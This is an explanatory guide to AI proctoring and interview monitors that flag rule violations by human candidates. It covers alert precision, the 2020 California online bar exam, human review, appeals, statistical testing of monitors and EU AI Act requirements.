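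An alert multiplies the odds of a violation by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 90% / 5% = 18. With a 2% base rate, the odds are 2 to 98 before the alert and 36 to 98 after it, a probability of 27%. Perfect sensitivity would raise that probability only to 29%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 42%. An employer that wants more trustworthy alerts should therefore reduce false positives first.

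Real systems can have this problem too. Ortin et al. (2025), in *A machine learning assistant for detecting fraudulent activities*, cite an exam monitor by Smirani and Boulahia that looked for internet browsing in screenshots. It caught 99.8% of violations and was 98.5% accurate, but its precision was 1.8%, or about 55 false alerts for each correct one. These figures imply that only about one case in 3,600 was a violation.

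### Small error rates in long calls

The 5% false-positive rate in the example applies to whole calls, so the rate per check has to be much lower. A monitor that checks a frame every five seconds makes 720 checks an hour. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in an hour is 1 − 0.999<sup>720</sup>, or 51%. To keep that chance at 5%, the model could produce only one false positive in about 14,000 checks.

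Requiring three positive checks in a row removes nearly all isolated mistakes, but not errors that persist from frame to frame. If errors were independent, the rule would cut the hourly risk of a false alert from 51% to less than one in a million. But suppose that in 3 of every 100 honest calls, a coat hangs over a chair and the model misclassifies it as a person in every frame. Those three calls would still produce a false alert, whether the rule required three positives or thirty. Requiring more than three would only make the monitor miss more short violations.

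A second check is more useful if it differs from the first. The software can run a second model, although that model may make the same mistake, or it can ask the candidate to move the coat. If a reviewer has already dismissed the coat, the software can group later alerts about the same part of the picture. Ortin et al.'s system limits repeats by alerting only when suspicious activity follows a normal screenshot.

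### The California bar exam

In October 2020, California held its first online bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021) describes the procedure. ExamSoft's software recorded the candidates for 9.5 hours over two days. An AI tool marked possible anomalies in the recordings, and a human proctor looked for anomalies separately. The State Bar then did its own review and notified each candidate it still suspected.

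The number of online candidates below comes from the State Bar of California, and the other counts come from ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*.

| Stage | Candidates | Share of online candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% |
| Flagged for review | 3,190 | 36% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 4.8% |
| Violation upheld by January 8, 2021 | 47 | 0.5% |

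The State Bar dropped 2,758 of the flagged cases without sending a notice and another 379 after sending one. Six were still pending. The 47 upheld cases are 1.5% of the flagged candidates and 11% of those who received a notice.

The 1.5% only approximates the software's precision. The State Bar upheld a notice only if it found "clear and convincing evidence", so some of the candidates it cleared may have broken a rule. Not all of the 47 had cheated, though. Their offences included leaving the camera's view and having food or drink in the room, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021). Nobody knows how many violations the software missed.

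The length of the exam probably contributed to the number of flags. If the risk was the same in every hour and the hours were independent, software with a 4.6% chance of flagging a candidate each hour would flag 36% of candidates over 9.5 hours, but only about 2% in a half-hour interview. In practice, the hours weren't independent, because a poor webcam or a badly lit room would cause flags throughout the exam.

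How a state handled the flags also mattered. ExamSoft left each state to decide what counted as a violation. New York, which used ExamSoft too, investigated 13 of its 5,150 candidates (0.25%). Lawyers for the California candidates said notices cited problems such as eyes intermittently out of view and audio that didn't work.

Erin Joyce, who represented some of the candidates, said the State Bar had sent notices without anyone reviewing the files. The State Bar said its staff had reviewed the flagged videos first. It later withdrew most of its accusations, so any review it did before sending the notices was too weak to support them.

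### ProctorU's withdrawal

In May 2021, the proctoring company ProctorU (2021) announced that it would stop selling services in which software flagged exam recordings for customers to review themselves. Its stated reasons were that customers weren't reviewing sessions consistently, the software could implicate honest people, and the reviews created too much work for teachers.

ProctorU's data showed that its customers had reviewed only about 11% of flagged sessions. Its examples of meaningless flags include a student rubbing their eyes and a dog barking. Reviewing one 60-minute exam taken by 150 students could require nine hours, or 3.6 minutes per student. ProctorU also sold human proctoring, so it had a commercial reason to make this argument, but the 11% figure came from its own customers and reflected badly on a product it had been selling.

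ProctorU also cited a University of Iowa audit in which teachers reviewed 14% of alerts. That figure applies to courses whose teachers had declined help from a central department, according to *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online* (Miller, 2020). Where the department handled the alerts, it reviewed more than 90% of them, and the university then made department review the default. The two groups of courses may have differed in other ways, but an employer should probably make alert review somebody's job rather than leave it to busy interviewers.

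Software vendors often say the customer makes all the decisions. EFF, a digital-rights group, calls this blame-shifting and points to ProctorU's finding that few teachers watch the recordings. If nobody opens an alert but a "high suspicion" label still affects how someone judges the candidate, the software has in effect made the decision. An employer can prevent this by hiding alerts from interviewers until a reviewer has confirmed them.

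### What human review adds

A reviewer can recognise a coat or a poster that triggered a false alert and take the circumstances into account. Suppose a reviewer looks at the 670 alerts from the 2% example, confirms 95% of the true ones and dismisses 90% of the false ones. That leaves 171 true and 49 false alerts, which raises precision from 27% to 78%. With a base rate of 0.2%, the same reviewer would raise it from 3.5% to only 26%, so about three out of four confirmed alerts would still be about innocent people.

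Ortin et al. tested human review during a live exam with 51 programming students. Their software analysed the students' screens, not webcam video, and sent alerts to five instructors. It caught all four students who broke the rules and raised two false alerts, which the instructors dismissed after checking the students' screens. Six alerts are too few to estimate precision reliably, and the instructors had far fewer alerts to handle than reviewers at a large employer might.

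Reviewer fatigue is a common worry. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) calls it tedious to watch a whole exam video for sideways glances, and the reviewers in the Twente trial gave up watching full recordings. Laboratory studies since the 1940s have found that people miss more signals after about half an hour of continuous monitoring.

Reviewing separate cases at one's own pace may be less of a problem. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied 360 specialists who read the mammograms of more than a million women. The share of cancers they detected didn't fall over 200 consecutive cases without a long break. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because of fewer false alarms. The specialists were highly trained and typically spent 36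 seconds on a case, so the result may not apply to an employer's staff. Still, it suggests giving reviewers short clips and letting them choose when to take breaks.

Reviewers may also miss violations because violations are rare. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports experiments in which people missed more targets and responded more slowly when targets appeared less often. A reviewer who has dismissed 28 false alerts in a row may dismiss the true one that follows. Airport security addresses this risk by adding simulated threats to screeners' X-ray images, and an employer could similarly mix staged violations into the alerts.

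A reviewer can make the opposite mistake by deferring to the software. If the alert is labeled "phone, 0.93", the reviewer is more likely to see a dark rectangle as a phone. Suppose such a reviewer confirms 95% of the true alerts but dismisses only half of the false ones. Precision in the 2% example is then 41% instead of 78%. ExamSoft's chief executive said its proctors reviewed recordings without knowing what the AI had found. An employer can copy this by showing the reviewer the clip without the label or score, asking what is visible, and mixing in clips the monitor didn't flag.

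Reviewers also differ. TOEFL Resources, a website about the English test, quotes a study that found some proctors were consistently lenient and others consistently strict. To reduce these differences, Duolingo recommends training proctors to apply the same standards and having several judge the same case.

Reviewers who open only the flagged moments can lack context, and they never see the violations that the monitor missed. A clip of a candidate talking to a flatmate looks bad if it leaves out the previous ten seconds, in which the flatmate walked in and the candidate asked them to leave, so the reviewer should be able to watch the surrounding minutes. In the 2% example, the 9,330 calls without an alert contain 20 violations. A random sample of 500 of those calls would contain only one violation on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none, so a clean sample can't establish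 that the monitor misses little.

### Choosing which cases to review

If the employer has more alerts than its reviewers can handle, the order of review matters. *Bayesian Selection Policies for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detectors* (Fauss, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing which test-takers to review. The method takes several scores for each person, such as the outputs of different detectors. It estimates how common rule-breakers are and how the scores are distributed among rule-breakers and among everyone else. It then uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each person broke the rules. After each round of reviews, it updates its estimates using the reviewers' verdicts and the scores of the people nobody reviewed.

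The team compared three ways of choosing whom to review. The "detection-greedy" policy picks the people most likely to have broken the rules. The "information-greedy" policy picks those whose probability of having broken them is closest to 50%, because the system learns most from their cases. The mixed policy starts with the most likely rule-breakers but shifts some reviews to uncertain cases if the previous round found fewer rule-breakers than predicted.

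For the mixed policy, let *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>K</sub> be the predicted probabilities for the *K* people reviewed in the last round. The expected number of rule-breakers among them is *μ* = Σ*q*<sub>k</sub>, with a standard deviation of *σ* = √(Σ*q*<sub>k</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>k</sub>)). If the reviewers found *d* rule-breakers and the shortfall *μ* − *d* is larger than *σ*, the share of reviews that goes to the most likely cases falls to *σ*/(*μ* − *d*). Suppose the system predicted a 60% probability for each of 20 people, so that *μ* = 12 and *σ* = 2.2, but the reviewers found only 5 rule-breakers. The share falls to 2.2/7, or 31%, so in the next round 7 of the 20 reviews go to the most likely cases and 13 to the most uncertain.

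The first test in *Bayesian Selection Policies* simulated 100 exams with 100 people each, about 20% of them rule-breakers, and allowed 10, 20 or 40 reviews per exam. The detection-greedy policy found the most rule-breakers overall. The mixed policy found fewer at first but caught up in later exams, and it needed about half as many exams to estimate the base rate equally well. The detection-greedy policy clearly outperformed the best standard classifier only with 20 reviews per exam, which matched the number of rule-breakers.

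The second test used 2,595 real responses from a language exam, 745 of which experts had labelled as plagiarised. At the larger numbers of reviews, a standard classifier did better than the detection-greedy policy by at most three percentage points. The team had tuned the standard classifiers on the results, which a real user couldn't do.

An employer could use detector and VLM scores in the same way, but neither test used video, and a 20% base rate is far higher than an employer should expect. The method also assumes that reviewers always reach the right verdict, and it can't make up for a shortage of reviewers. If 200 of the 10,000 calls contain a violation and the employer can review 100 calls, it will find at most half of the violations, even with a perfect ranking. For a small employer, opening the highest-scoring alerts first is probably good enough.

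### Matching the response to the evidence

An employer doesn't have to be certain before it does anything, because some responses do little harm to an honest candidate. Let *p* be the probability of a violation, *B* the benefit of responding to a real one, and *H* the harm of responding in the same way to an honest person. The response is worthwhile on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that

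*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Sinharay and Johnson (2025), in *Application of Bayesian Decision Theory in Detecting Test Fraud*, also base a decision rule on the probability of fraud given the evidence. The values of *H*/*B* below are invented, and each employer has to choose its own.

| Response | *H*/*B* | Minimum probability | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alert and save the frame | 0.01 | 1% | Any alert |
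| Ask the candidate to show the room | 0.25 | 20% | An alert, unless violations are very rare |
| Pause the call | 1 | 50% | A reviewer's confirmation during the call |
| Reject or penalise the candidate | 19 | 95% | A clear picture of the violation, a second reviewer and the candidate's reply |

With a base rate of 2%, an unreviewed alert has a 27% chance of being correct, which is enough to justify asking the candidate to show the room. With a base rate of 0.2%, the chance is 3.5%, so the software should only log the alert for a reviewer. If the competent reviewer confirms the alert, the chance rises to 78% at the higher base rate, which would justify a pause, and to 26% at the lower one, which would justify a request to see the room. Neither figure would justify a penalty.

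Asking to see the room provides new evidence, but it also warns the candidate. If the request exposed half of the violators among the 670 candidates with an alert in the 2% example, the other 90 violators and 490 honest people would show a clear room. The probability of a violation for someone with a clear room would then be about 16%, down from 27% before the request. A clear room is a good reason to continue the call, but it doesn't prove that the alert was false, because the candidate may have hidden the phone.

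A mild response can also be enough to stop a violation. The four students caught by Ortin et al. received a pop-up warning, and the instructors saw no further violations from them. ProctorU argued in Times Higher Education that a live proctor can correct behaviour before a teacher has to judge it. For an employer that mainly wants a fair interview, a prompt such as "Please put the phone away" may work better than a penalty afterwards.

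Pausing the call does more harm, because it can upset an honest candidate and waste their time. The University of Wisconsin–Madison turned off automatic pauses after students complained that the software didn't recognise their faces. If no reviewer is available during the call, the software should save the evidence and let the interview continue.

A penalty should never be based on the number of alerts, since a single object, such as a coat, can cause hundreds. A second reviewer who sees the same blurred frame may repeat the first one's mistake, so additional evidence should come from somewhere else, such as a clearer frame, a second camera or the candidate's own account.

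### Notice and appeal

To treat candidates fairly, an employer can send them the rules with the invitation, explain that software will watch for violations, and offer a short test call beforehand. Honest candidates can then clear the room and ask about any exceptions they need. Some universities have similar rules for online proctoring. Texas A&M University-Commerce's *Considerations for Using Online Proctoring Service* requires teachers to tell students about the software in the syllabus and again each time they use it, and says the software is not to be used as a "gotcha" tool. Chico State's *Proctorio Faculty FAQ* also requires a practice test.

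If an alert could count against a candidate, the employer should describe the suspected violation, say when it happened and show the saved frame. ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reports that candidates had 10 days to reply to their notices, but some said theirs had no date. Reginald Dulaney received a notice for using an electronic device. He had phoned for technical help after his laptop crashed during the first question. A monitor would have been correct to report his phone, but a reviewer who saw only the video might have mistaken the call for cheating.

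The notice should also make clear that the employer hasn't reached a decision. California's notices weren't findings of guilt, but many candidates panicked, and the State Bar later said it would make this clearer. If the reviewer dismisses the alert, the candidate may still benefit from knowing what caused it. One of the University of Iowa's *Sample Messages* tells a student that noise probably triggered the flag, that the teacher doesn't suspect misconduct, and how to avoid the problem next time.

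A candidate who disagrees with the decision should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in it. California offered a hearing, then an appeal to a committee and finally to the state's Supreme Court, but not for offences it considered "indisputable", such as leaving the camera's view. That exception is risky if the software sometimes misses faces. One of Joyce's clients received a notice that the software had found him "not present", and the State Bar later cleared him.

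Appeals also have to be quick. During hearings and appeals, California withheld candidates' scores and didn't let them take the next exam. An employer that fills the job while an appeal is pending has in effect already rejected the candidate. For a half-hour interview, the simplest remedy is often to offer a second one with a person watching, which is a much smaller burden than a wrongful rejection. The employer should keep the recording until the case is closed and then delete it, as the California Supreme Court expected the State Bar to do with candidates' personal data.

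## Testing a monitor before relying on it

An employer has to measure its monitor's error rates on calls like its own, because no published study covers its particular combination of rule, model, prompt and rooms. False alerts may be rare, and a small test can easily miss them, so measuring the rates can take hundreds of test calls.

### Setting up the test

The employer should start by writing down the rule and what it will count. For interviews, the best unit is the call, since each candidate either gets an alert or doesn't. The employer also has to decide how to count calls that drop and reconnect. In the Twente trial of Proctorio, technical problems forced some students to restart the exam, one of them five times, so Bergmans and colleagues had 40 recordings of 30 students. Counting each recording separately would count that student six times.

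The employer also needs a rule for scoring crashes. Ma and colleagues count failures, timeouts and unusable replies as wrong answers when they calculate a model's accuracy on questions about video. A call monitor that crashes raises no alert, so a crash on a call without a violation looks like a correct silence. The employer should count a crash during a violation as a miss, not count a crash on a call without a violation as a correct silence, and report how many crashes of each kind occurred.

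Volunteers then record staged violations, each with a matching innocent scene in the same room. For example, a volunteer reads from notes in one call and handles the permitted sheet in its clear sleeve in the next. Other pairs are a flatmate in the doorway and a coat on the door, or a phone and a dark wallet. Without these pairs, a monitor could score well by reacting to anything unusual. Volunteers should also invent some violations themselves, as the Twente cheaters did, because a script includes only what its writer thought of. Some violations should happen out of the camera's view, and the employer should report the results for those separately.

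The innocent scenes are deliberately difficult, so they show what causes false alarms but not how often the monitor will flag honest candidates. To measure that rate, the employer needs ordinary calls in which volunteers follow the rule and otherwise behave as they would in an interview.

All these calls should use the volunteers' own laptops, rooms and internet connections, and the employer's usual call software. Some should take place after dark and some with a window behind the volunteer. The employer should save the full video that reaches the monitor, not just the sampled frames, so that it can later test a different frame rate on the same calls.

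Next, the employer divides the calls into a development set, for adjusting the prompt and other settings, and a test set that nobody uses until those settings are final. No volunteer or room should appear in both. In the Twente trial, the default settings put only one of the six cheaters among the most suspicious 20%. Settings designed to catch those six added two more, but Bergmans and colleagues warn that settings chosen by knowing who cheated may not be useful in general.

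Trying many prompts on the test set has the same effect. Suppose ten prompts all have a true sensitivity of 80%, and the employer tests each on 60 violations. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average, by luck. Different prompts usually miss many of the same violations, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but the best score would still be too high.

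The people who label the test calls shouldn't see the monitor's answers. Bergmans and colleagues acknowledge that the Twente reviewers' findings weren't completely independent of the software, because the reviewers could see which moments Proctorio had marked. Each recording also had only one reviewer. The employer should have two people label every call separately. This includes the staged calls, since a volunteer may hold up a phone that never enters the camera's view.

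### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the monitor raises no alerts in *n* clean calls. If its true false-positive rate is *F* and the calls are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *F*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *F*, ln(1 − *F*) is close to −*F*, so

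*F* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean calls, none with an alert | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a monitor raises no false alerts on 300 clean calls, its true false-alert rate could still be as high as about 1%, or roughly 100 false alerts in 10,000 clean calls. If it flags 3 of the 300, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%.

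The same reasoning applies to the six Twente cheaters, none of whom Proctorio flagged. If its true sensitivity was *S*, the chance of missing all six was (1 − *S*)<sup>6</sup>. The two-sided 95% interval that most studies report allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Setting (1 − *S*)<sup>6</sup> to 0.025 gives an upper limit of 46% for *S*. The trial is therefore compatible with software that catches nearly half of such cheaters, although Bergmans and colleagues put the sensitivity at "very close to zero".

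The human reviewers caught one of the six cheaters, which gives an interval from 0.4% to 64%, so the trial can't show that they did better than the software. Proctorio flagged none of the 24 honest students, but its false-positive rate could still have been as high as 14%. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they assume that the cheaters acted independently. The six could discuss their plans, and the paper lists only three main methods among them: virtual desktops, audio calls and WhatsApp.

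Measuring sensitivity takes fewer calls than measuring a low false-positive rate, because the estimate can be less precise and still be useful. If the monitor catches 54 of 60 staged violations, its measured sensitivity is 90%, and its true sensitivity is at least 81% at 95% confidence. The employer needs about 60 staged violations of each kind, since a monitor that detects people easily may still miss paper.

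### Why frames aren't separate tests

The 1,800 frames of a half-hour call show the same person, room and lighting, so errors tend to repeat and the frames can't be counted as 1,800 independent tests. If there is no coat on the door, none of the frames test how the monitor handles one. A call without a false alert counts as one success, which by the equation above is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 95% per call.

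A standard correction estimates how much information repeated measurements contain. If each of *c* calls supplies *m* frames, and the errors on two frames of the same call have a correlation of *ρ*, the frames are worth about

*cm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent frames. With 10 calls, 1,800 frames per call and a correlation of 0.5, the 18,000 frames are worth about 20.

The correction also applies to repeated calls by the same volunteers. If 30 people record 10 clean calls each and the correlation between calls by the same person is 0.3, the 300 calls provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. Even if the monitor raises no false alarms, its false-positive rate could then be as high as 3.7%, instead of 1%. The employer will learn more from a new volunteer in a new room than from another call with someone who has already taken part.

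### Comparing groups of candidates

Comparing false-positive rates between groups takes far more calls. To distinguish a rate of *F*<sub>1</sub> in one group from *F*<sub>2</sub> in another, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*F*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>) + *F*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *F*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*F*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>2</sub>)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

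| False-positive rates to distinguish | Clean calls needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% and 7% | about 270 |
| 3% and 12% | about 130 |

With 300 calls in each group, the employer would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 4%. A finding of "no significant difference" would then be weak evidence that the monitor is fair. Few employers can record more than 2,000 clean calls for one comparison, but a supplier with many customers could, and a buyer should ask for the counts.

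### When to test again

The results apply only to the system the employer tested. Sensitivity can change a great deal with a new model version, as it did across the three Gemini Flash versions in the fall-detection test, or with one extra sentence in the prompt. A higher frame rate also raises the risk of a false alert during a call. If each clean frame independently has a 0.01% chance of triggering one, the risk over a half-hour call is 3.5% at one frame every five seconds and 16% at one per second.

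Ma and colleagues argue that a streaming system's score is meaningful only alongside the conditions of the run, such as how the system keeps earlier frames and which components the measurement includes. For a call monitor, the test record should list the model version, prompt, frame interval, image resolution, alert rule and any object detector in front of the VLM. If any of these changes, the monitor needs a new test.

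Retesting can take little work if the employer runs the old and new versions on the same saved calls and reviews only their disagreements. Suppose the old version caught 10 violations that the new one missed, and the new one caught 2 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. Once the employer has used these calls to adjust the new version, they belong in the development set, and the final test needs new calls.

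### Checking the monitor in use

A monitor's sensitivity may fall if the provider changes the model without notice or candidates find new ways around the rule. The employer can check for this by having staff pose as candidates and break the rule in, say, 20 calls a month, without the reviewers knowing which calls these are. If the employer investigates whenever the monitor catches fewer than 15, a monitor that still has 90% sensitivity will trigger an investigation in about 1% of months. A monitor whose sensitivity has dropped to 70% will trigger one in 58% of months and has an 83% chance of triggering at least one in two months.

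Staged calls contain only violations that the staff thought of, so the random review of calls without alerts is still needed to find new methods. Even if that review finds no violations, the monitor's sensitivity may be low. In the earlier example of 10,000 calls, suppose reviewers check 300 of the 9,330 calls without an alert and find nothing. By the rule of three, the monitor could still have missed as many as 93 violations. It caught 180, so its sensitivity could be as low as 66%.

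### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if educational institutions use them to monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this as covering both remote and on-site tests, whether the software works live or analyses recordings afterwards. Checking homework for plagiarism falls outside this category.

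The draft exempts a system that a human proctor uses only to confirm an existing suspicion. A monitor that raises the alert first, for a person to check, doesn't fit that exemption. Systems that profile people are always high-risk, even if they would otherwise qualify for an exemption.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes AI for recruiting and evaluating job candidates, as well as AI for monitoring student tests. It probably covers an interview monitor whose alerts can affect who gets the job. Since February 2025, the Act has also separately banned AI that infers emotions in education or the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban is another reason not to build a monitor that looks for nervousness.

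The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use to state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The EU AI Act sets no minimum percentage. A buyer should look for sensitivity and the false-positive rate per call rather than a single accuracy figure.

People must also be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, according to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that they must be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. A reviewer who knows that the monitor misses a third of documents is less likely to treat the lack of an alert as proof that there were no documents.

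These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. Systems on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Replacing the VLM in an older exam monitor might count as a significant change, so a university should get legal advice first.

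The same regulation lets providers and users of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and must delete the sensitive data when they no longer need it. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, has appeared and the rest are still in development. For now, an employer has to choose and justify its own accuracy thresholds.

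### An example test report

The figures in this example are invented. The limits are one-sided at 95% confidence, and the employer set the requirements before the test.

**Rule:** No other person, second screen or document may be in the room, except one sheet in a clear sleeve.

**System:** One fixed VLM version and prompt, one frame per second, and an alert after two positive frames in a row.

The test uses 600 ordinary calls without violations from 600 volunteers, 180 calls with visible violations, 180 matching innocent calls and 30 calls with violations out of view. None of these volunteers took part in development.

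**Scoring:** Two people labelled each call without seeing the alerts. The monitor crashed in three calls with visible violations, which count as misses.

| Measure | Result | 95% limit | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts, ordinary calls | 6 of 600 (1.0%) | At most 2.0% | At most 3% | Pass |
| Other person caught | 58 of 60 (97%) | At least 90% | At least 80% | Pass |
| Second screen caught | 54 of 60 (90%) | At least 81% | At least 80% | Pass |
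| Document caught | 41 of 60 (68%) | At least 57% | At least 80% | Fail |
| False alerts, matching innocent calls | 14 of 180 (8%) | Not calculated | None | Mostly coats and picture frames |
| Out-of-view violations caught | 1 of 30 (3%) | Not calculated | None | Camera can't enforce this part of the rule |
| False alerts, darker and lighter skin | 4 of 300 and 2 of 300 | Not calculated | No large gap | Inconclusive |

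The false-alert rate was twice as high for volunteers with darker skin, but there were only six false alerts, so the two-sided 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.3 to 22.

The employer accepts the monitor for detecting other people and second screens for six months. It keeps the document alerts, but interviewers will also ask every candidate to show the desk, because the monitor misses too many documents. A reviewer must check every alert, and the employer will not penalize any candidate because of an alert alone. During this period, the employer will record another 840 clean calls from each skin-tone group, enough to detect a difference between 2% and 4%. The acceptance lapses if the model, prompt or frame rate changes, or if the monitor catches fewer than 15 of the 20 staged violations involving people and screens in any month.
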